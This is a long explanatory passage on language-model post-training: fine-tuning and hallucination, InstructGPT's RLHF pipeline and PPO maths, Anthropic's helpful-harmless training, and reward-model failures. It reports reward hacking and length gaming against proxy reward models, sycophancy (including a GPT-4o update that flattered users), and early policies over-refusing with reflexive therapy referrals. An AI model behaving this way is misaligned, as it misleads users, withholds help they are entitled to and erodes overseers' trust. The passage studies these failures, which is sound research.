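Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

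C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ on T

The program may contain compressed fine-tuning data, a small set of changes to the weights, or a good prompt. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without the pre-trained model but only a short one with it.

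The team tested three models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Reaching a base model's best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same performance.

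The evidence gives both sides some support. Adapting a model to a task can take very little information, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. But the critics were right that the last part of the improvement can take much more. A short program also doesn't prove that only the format changed, because a small change could alter how the model uses what it has learned.

### Facts the model does not know

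The imitation models' mistakes fit an argument that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made in 2023. If a labeler's correct answer contains a fact that the model never learned, the loss still rewards the model for producing that answer. Training may therefore teach it to guess when it doesn't know. Demonstrations from a stronger model would be especially risky, since they are likely to contain many such facts.

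Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked it thousands of short factual questions, 170 times each, varying the examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the tuned models on other questions.

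The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. But after 50 passes through a dataset containing only unknown facts, overall accuracy had fallen to 25.8%, from 37.5% with early stopping. On questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

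Across all the datasets, accuracy changed almost linearly with the number of known and unknown facts the model learned. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the dataset lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, and learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7. The harm also spread to unrelated kinds of questions. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to wrong answers about who founded a company. Later work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests one reason: after training on new facts, a model assigns more probability to the answers it learned, even where they are irrelevant.

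Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, the model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That is 36% right and 22% wrong over the whole test, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for a model trained on the original answers. The new labels removed more than half of the errors, but the model also gave fewer correct answers.

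The study covers one model and very short answers, and it uses wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination. Even so, it affected practice. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 chose instruction-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pre-training.

In the dispute about style, the slow learning of new facts supports the view that knowledge comes mostly from pre-training. But fine-tuning also taught the model something beyond format, since the choice of examples changed how well it used that knowledge even when the format stayed the same. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right.

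### Mistakes that demonstrations miss

Relabeling works only if the developer knows in advance which facts the model hasn't learned. A comparison between two of the model's own answers can directly penalize a made-up answer if the judge notices it. Adding more correct demonstrations would not single out the made-up answer for a penalty, because their loss treats "Shark" and "Dog" alike.

The loss can be a poor measure of progress because it reflects how well the model predicts other people's text. Zhou and colleagues tracked it on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples while training LIMA. The loss rose as training went on, which is normally a sign to stop, but the model's own answers improved. The team therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

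## The three-stage pipeline of InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI's summarization project had trained models from comparisons on a single task, while FLAN and T0 had been trained on many tasks from demonstrations alone. InstructGPT combined the two approaches. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on demonstrations, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then used PPO to train the fine-tuned models to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

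### Prompts and labelers

OpenAI wanted prompts like those of real users, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labelers wrote the first prompts. OpenAI used these to train an early version of InstructGPT on demonstrations only, and released it for testing in early 2021. Most of the later prompts came from customers who tried that version in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models.

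| Stage | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations contain fewer distinct instructions than training items because, early in the project, labelers wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and the team turned each set into several items. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on the labelers' prompts and 88 on the customers'.

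About 40 contractors produced this data and carried out the main evaluations. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized sensitive text and how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. They prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the models were evaluated by a somewhat different standard from the one used in training.

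### From rankings to a reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The models began to overfit after one pass, judging by the loss on held-out demonstrations, but further training still improved people's ratings of their outputs. Zhou and colleagues later saw the same pattern with LIMA.

PPO started from separate copies of GPT-3 rather than from these SFT models. The team had fine-tuned those copies for only two passes, with 10% pre-training text mixed in. The published SFT results therefore do not describe the exact model that PPO improved, which matters when comparing the stages.

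For the reward model, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap heavily, since each answer appears in K−1 of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single answer could drive up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfit within one pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

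loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

Each term is the pairwise loss from the summarization project. Grouping the pairs also saves compute, because the network scores nine answers once each and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs. Handling the pairs separately would take 72 scorings.

Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, with losses from 0.13 to 0.47. The sixth pair, B and C, is in the wrong order and has a loss of 0.97, about 40% of the total. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.40.

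The team used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter one could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed far more compute. In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which labelers agreed with each other, so there was little room for improvement.

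### How PPO turns a score into an update

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a language model, the policy, which is the model being trained, starts each round by writing answers to a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT). The reward model then gives each finished answer one score.

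The simplest way to use the scores is to change the log probability of each token the policy wrote in proportion to the token's advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected before that token. This update has the same form as a supervised one, except that the model wrote the text itself and the advantage can be negative, which makes the token less likely.

A second trained network, the value network, supplies that expectation. It takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. InstructGPT's value network started as a copy of the reward model and learned by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

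The KL penalty is part of the reward at this stage. After every token, the trainer subtracts β times that token's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, with β set to 0.02. It adds the reward model's score only at the last token. Over a whole answer, the token penalties add up to the same penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used.

For each token, the trainer then computes how far the value network's prediction was off:

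δ = reward at this token + prediction after it − prediction before it

The advantage is this token's δ plus λ times the next token's δ, λ² times the δ after that, and so on, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose the policy answers "Name a mammal." with "A whale" and an end marker, and the reward model scores the answer 1.0.

| Token | Prediction before it | KL penalty | Advantage if λ = 0 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
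|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| whale | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| End marker | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The value network's prediction rises from 0.40 to 0.90 once the policy has written "whale". After the penalty of 0.04, that leaves an advantage of 0.46 at λ = 0, so "whale" gets most of the credit. At λ = 1, every token also gets credit for whatever followed it, so even "A" has a large positive advantage. Lowering λ makes each token's advantage depend less on which tokens happened to be sampled later and more on the accuracy of the value network.

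### Clipping

Generating answers is slow, so making several updates from each batch saves time. After the first update, though, the policy differs slightly from the model that wrote the answers. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same samples often changed a policy so much that they ruined it.

PPO therefore tracks a ratio for each token: its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The objective to maximize is

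min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Take a token with an advantage of 1 whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15. Its ratio is 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5, the clipped product is 1.2, and the objective takes the smaller. Raising the probability further would leave the objective at 1.2, so this token no longer contributes to the update. The minimum matters when a token has moved in the wrong direction:

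| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises its probability |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers its probability |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the policy gradient once its probability ratio has passed the clipping threshold in the direction its advantage favors. Updates for other tokens change the same weights, so they may still move the ratio further. If the ratio has moved in the opposite direction, the token still contributes to the gradient, which allows the error to be corrected.

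On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with the clipping parameter ε set to 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so the result is weak evidence of how much clipping helps a language model. Clipping is still part of standard PPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes clipping as a low-compute approximation to methods that explicitly limit each policy change.

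InstructGPT's trainer split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and used each part once. The whole run used 256,000 answers, or 500 batches and about eight answers per prompt. Over that many batches, clipping alone would let the policy drift a long way, since it only compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. The KL penalty limits this drift by comparing the policy with a fixed model.

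This stage requires four networks in memory. The trainer updates the policy and the value network, and uses the frozen reward model for the scores and the frozen reference model for the KL penalty. The old probabilities in the ratio don't require a fifth network, because the trainer can store them as numbers. For the largest InstructGPT, two of the networks had 175 billion parameters and two had 6 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, their weights take up about 724 gigabytes, roughly twice as much as the policy's alone, and training requires a good deal of memory beyond the weights. GRPO, a later algorithm, doesn't use a value network.

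### What demonstrations achieved and what PPO added

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that showed it how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

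The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. A separate group of labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3 combine the effects of demonstrations and PPO. To separate them, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often labelers preferred each model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's output 73.4% of the time, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data and 29.8% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data.

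The T0 and FLAN figures show how much the choice of demonstrations matters. All three supervised models started from GPT-3, but T0 and FLAN did worse than the SFT model even though each was trained on about a million examples and the SFT model on fewer than 13,000. About 57% of customers' requests asked the model to write something or brainstorm, and only about 18% were classification or question answering, which are common in academic datasets. In the overall ranking, plain GPT-3 came last, GPT-3 with a good prompt did better, and the SFT model did better still.

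The 73.4% shows that training on tens of thousands of ranked prompts, in addition to the demonstrations, brought another large improvement. As with the summarization project, nobody tested whether spending the same hours on more demonstrations would have worked as well.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues described the improvements over GPT-3 as small but significant when humans judged the answers. The gains looked larger by an automatic measure, and almost all of them seemed to come from PPO. By that measure, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 75% for the largest model trained with PPO alone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic measure overstated the gains from PPO.

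Some of InstructGPT's mistakes may come from the labels. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed several possibilities. The researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging in general.

### The alignment tax

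PPO also made the models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, because training a model to behave as people want can reduce its performance elsewhere. They designed a version of PPO, called PPO-ptx, to lessen these declines. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
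|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx adds pre-training to the PPO objective:

objective = average penalized reward + γ × average log probability of pre-training text

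The added term is ordinary next-token prediction on text from GPT-3's original training data. The team used eight passages of this text for every answer the policy wrote, and set γ to 27.8. Labelers liked the resulting PPO-ptx models about as much as those trained with PPO alone. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to remove the benchmark losses by strengthening the KL penalty. On the smallest model, they raised its coefficient β to 2.0, 100 times the usual value, but the losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty only applies to answers to customers' prompts, which rarely resemble a reading comprehension test, while the pre-training term covers a much wider range of text.

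Mixing pretraining data into PPO did not fully restore the lost performance. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the PPO-ptx model scored 15.2. The SFT model scored only 15.8, so PPO can't account for the whole drop. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores also doesn't directly measure PPO's effect, because PPO started from more lightly tuned models.

InstructGPT's fine-tuning took far less compute than pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day) and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

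### Whose preferences

InstructGPT learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to claim that it had learned human values. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35. Usually only one contractor labeled each comparison, so the data rarely recorded disagreement.

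The contractors' choices also reflected the choices of other people. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases. Most of the prompts came from customers, who had come off a waitlist that OpenAI started with its own employees. A customer's interests may differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company may want its chatbot to keep people talking as long as possible.

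The held-out labelers' similar judgments don't resolve this question, because they were hired through the same companies as the original labelers, and their agreement doesn't show what groups absent from both sets would prefer. The researchers thought it impossible to train a model that satisfied everyone at once, and suggested that different groups might use models trained or prompted to reflect their own values.

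Because training prioritized helpfulness, InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when the request was harmful. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic described an assistant it had trained to refuse such requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behavior, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply.

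| Part of the dataset | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Model before preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Replies picked by an early reward model, usually from 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 |

Most of the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. The project skipped supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations and started from a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The team also gave workers much more freedom than OpenAI did, letting them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

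Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this for large reward models, but some early policies still advised users to seek therapy at any sign of distress. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to their data collection, in which workers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply. The data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was an easy way to score well. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

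Anthropic's results on the alignment tax were more encouraging. RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models, but it raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no solved examples, and made little difference to them when the prompt contained some. Bai and colleagues got these results without mixing in pre-training text. The two projects used different models and data, and mostly different benchmarks. Anthropic's benchmarks did not include SQuADv2, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT lost the most, so the tax may depend on the task as much as on the method.

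### Fresh labels every week

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from supervised models. As PPO improves a policy, its answers become better than most of those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model has little data for distinguishing a good answer from a very good one. Bai and colleagues therefore used their latest RLHF models to collect new comparisons from crowd workers, added these to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the combined data. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and called it "iterated online" training, although each round produced a new model instead of continuing to train the same one.

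The final reward model predicted workers' choices correctly 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data. Better answers were harder to tell apart, which is a reason to collect more comparisons between them.

Workers clearly preferred the models trained with the new data, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To rule out these explanations, the team compared two policies trained with the same settings and the same amount of data. One used the 44,000 base comparisons on helpfulness, and the other used an equal mixture of base, rejection-sampling and online data. Workers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

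That is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful, but weaker evidence for the weekly schedule, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs only a reward model and no repeated reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues thought that their workers had probably got better at the job during the project, which may also have improved the labels.

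## Failures of learned reward models, 2020–2026

Anthropic relabeled weekly because every learned reward model only approximates people's judgment, based on a limited sample of their choices. Training a policy against the reward model favors whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. With enough training, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization and see it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

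Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimization of a reward model in 2020. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with Reddit users' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse, although the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually the summaries it scored higher were those labelers liked less. One over-optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the imitation model, well over ten times that of the project's final policies.

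### The shape of the curve

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. After optimizing against a proxy, they could score the answers with the gold model to measure their true quality.

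They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the initial policy. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the initial policy, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

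reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

In both, α describes the gains from optimization and β describes how fast they erode. Their values depend on the reward model. An example for best-of-n uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n, approximate) | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
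| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which gives d = α/2β = 2 and a peak score of α²/4β = 1. Sampling 22,000 answers instead of 147 lowers the score, and sampling 24 million eliminates the entire gain. Halving β would double the peak score and quadruple the KL divergence where it occurs.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

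PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL divergence of 10 corresponds to different gains for the two methods. When the results were plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence, the methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Why the true score falls

Part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will, on average, score only 1 point above average on the gold model, because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. This effect makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it never makes the gold score fall.

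Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the policy generating answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that extra length always improves an answer. The policy then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Larger reward models helped. In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α stayed almost constant. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes through the same data reduced the loss only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

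In a limited comparison, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the larger policy did not exploit a weak reward model faster. The larger policy started out better and gained less.

These experiments probably understate the problem in one respect, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have made similar mistakes. DPO drops the reward model but can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

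### Penalties, fresh labels and ensembles

The standard protection is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, so in this setup it worked much like ending training early. It also allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance, with no matching gain in the gold score. The team warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. The penalty also has other uses, such as keeping text fluent.

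Fresh labels address the cause, since they cover the policy's new answers. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the gold score ends β × d × ln k higher than after a single run. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 6 goes far past the peak and ends at a gold score of 0.6, while two runs of 3 units each would end at 2.7. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that distances simply add up, neither of which the team tested. It must also fail for very short steps, since otherwise more frequent relabeling could raise the gold score without limit.

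Ensembles require fewer resources. The developer trains several reward models and distrusts answers on which they disagree, for instance by using the lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will agree and still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

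How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many comparisons the reward model has seen. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The argument treats answers as random draws from a normal distribution of quality. The best of N such draws improves only as the square root of ln N. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so it can't help a policy do better than picking the best of those. A KL divergence much larger than ln M therefore buys nothing more and risks over-optimization.

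Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With M as the number of comparisons, √(ln M) fit the peak gains very well and much better than M or √M, though ln M was almost as good for the smallest proxy. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy.

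### Length

Over-optimization curves show that a reward model goes wrong, but not which errors it makes. One of the most common errors is to reward answers for being long, which Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement from PPO came from length.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model was instructed to write both the better and the worse replies. The researchers grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band, so that any gain within a band couldn't come from a large change in length.

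| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO made the answers so long that few length bands contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, but the share was still only 15%. The share for Stack may be higher because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit, which left PPO little room to lengthen them.

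For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for answers close to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on learned preferences. AI judges decided these win rates and may themselves favor length, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length reward did and won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also removed most of the benefit on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

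The data had a fairly small bias toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified this bias. They learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs where they made confident predictions, right or wrong, they favored the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues tried many remedies, but none worked on every dataset. Tripling the KL penalty, penalizing length and ignoring very long answers all reduced the reward, and the last two often made training fail. Balancing the preference data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, gave the best single result. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model, and still beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the policy trained with balanced data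 lost to standard PPO, and on WebGPT the reward model was only 53% accurate, close to guessing.

### Testing a reward model before using it

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the better answer in pairs it hasn't seen. The Stack result shows why this can mislead. Balancing the data lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 62% but led to a better policy. Some of the lost accuracy had come from length, which predicts people's choices in a fixed set of pairs but is easy for a policy to exploit.

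Gao and colleagues found some weak evidence that held-out loss does predict a reward model's robustness. In their experiments, reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to hold up about equally well under best-of-n sampling, whether they had reached that loss through model size or more data. But the gold model labeled both the training and test comparisons, so the held-out loss directly measured agreement with the preferences the team cared about.

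Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues designed RewardBench 2, published in 2025, to be harder than earlier tests of this kind. It uses new prompts written by people, and in most of the test the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Their scores closely tracked the results of best-of-n sampling, but predicted the results of PPO less reliably, particularly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

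### Sycophancy

A reward model can also favor answers that agree with the user, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. This can be harder to spot than a preference for longer answers, because the labelers may have made the same mistake.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that knew the right author often analyzed the poem as Plath's. If the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

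"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) tested whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a simple statistical model used these features to predict which reply human raters had chosen. It was right 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But each feature had a modest effect, changing the chance of a reply being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

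The data both encourage and discourage sycophancy, and when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the same reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to its prompt. Best-of-n sampling with this version gave more truthful answers than sampling with the original. The original reward model could therefore identify truthful answers to some extent but did not give truth enough weight.

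The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's account gives no results from retraining the model without the new reward, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

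A small trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured the same user preferences that had caused it. Users who like being agreed with will also prefer the more agreeable model in a test.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Sycophancy does not come only from preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, review conflicting earlier results, including base models that readily agreed with users and others that hardly did. They suspected that part of the conflict came from measuring sycophancy by how often models changed their answers. Suppose a user's claim shifts each of two models by 1.5 points of log-odds towards a wrong answer. A model that favored the right answer by 2 points will keep it, but one that favored it by 1 point will switch. Counting switches makes the second model look more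 sycophantic, although the claim moved both equally.

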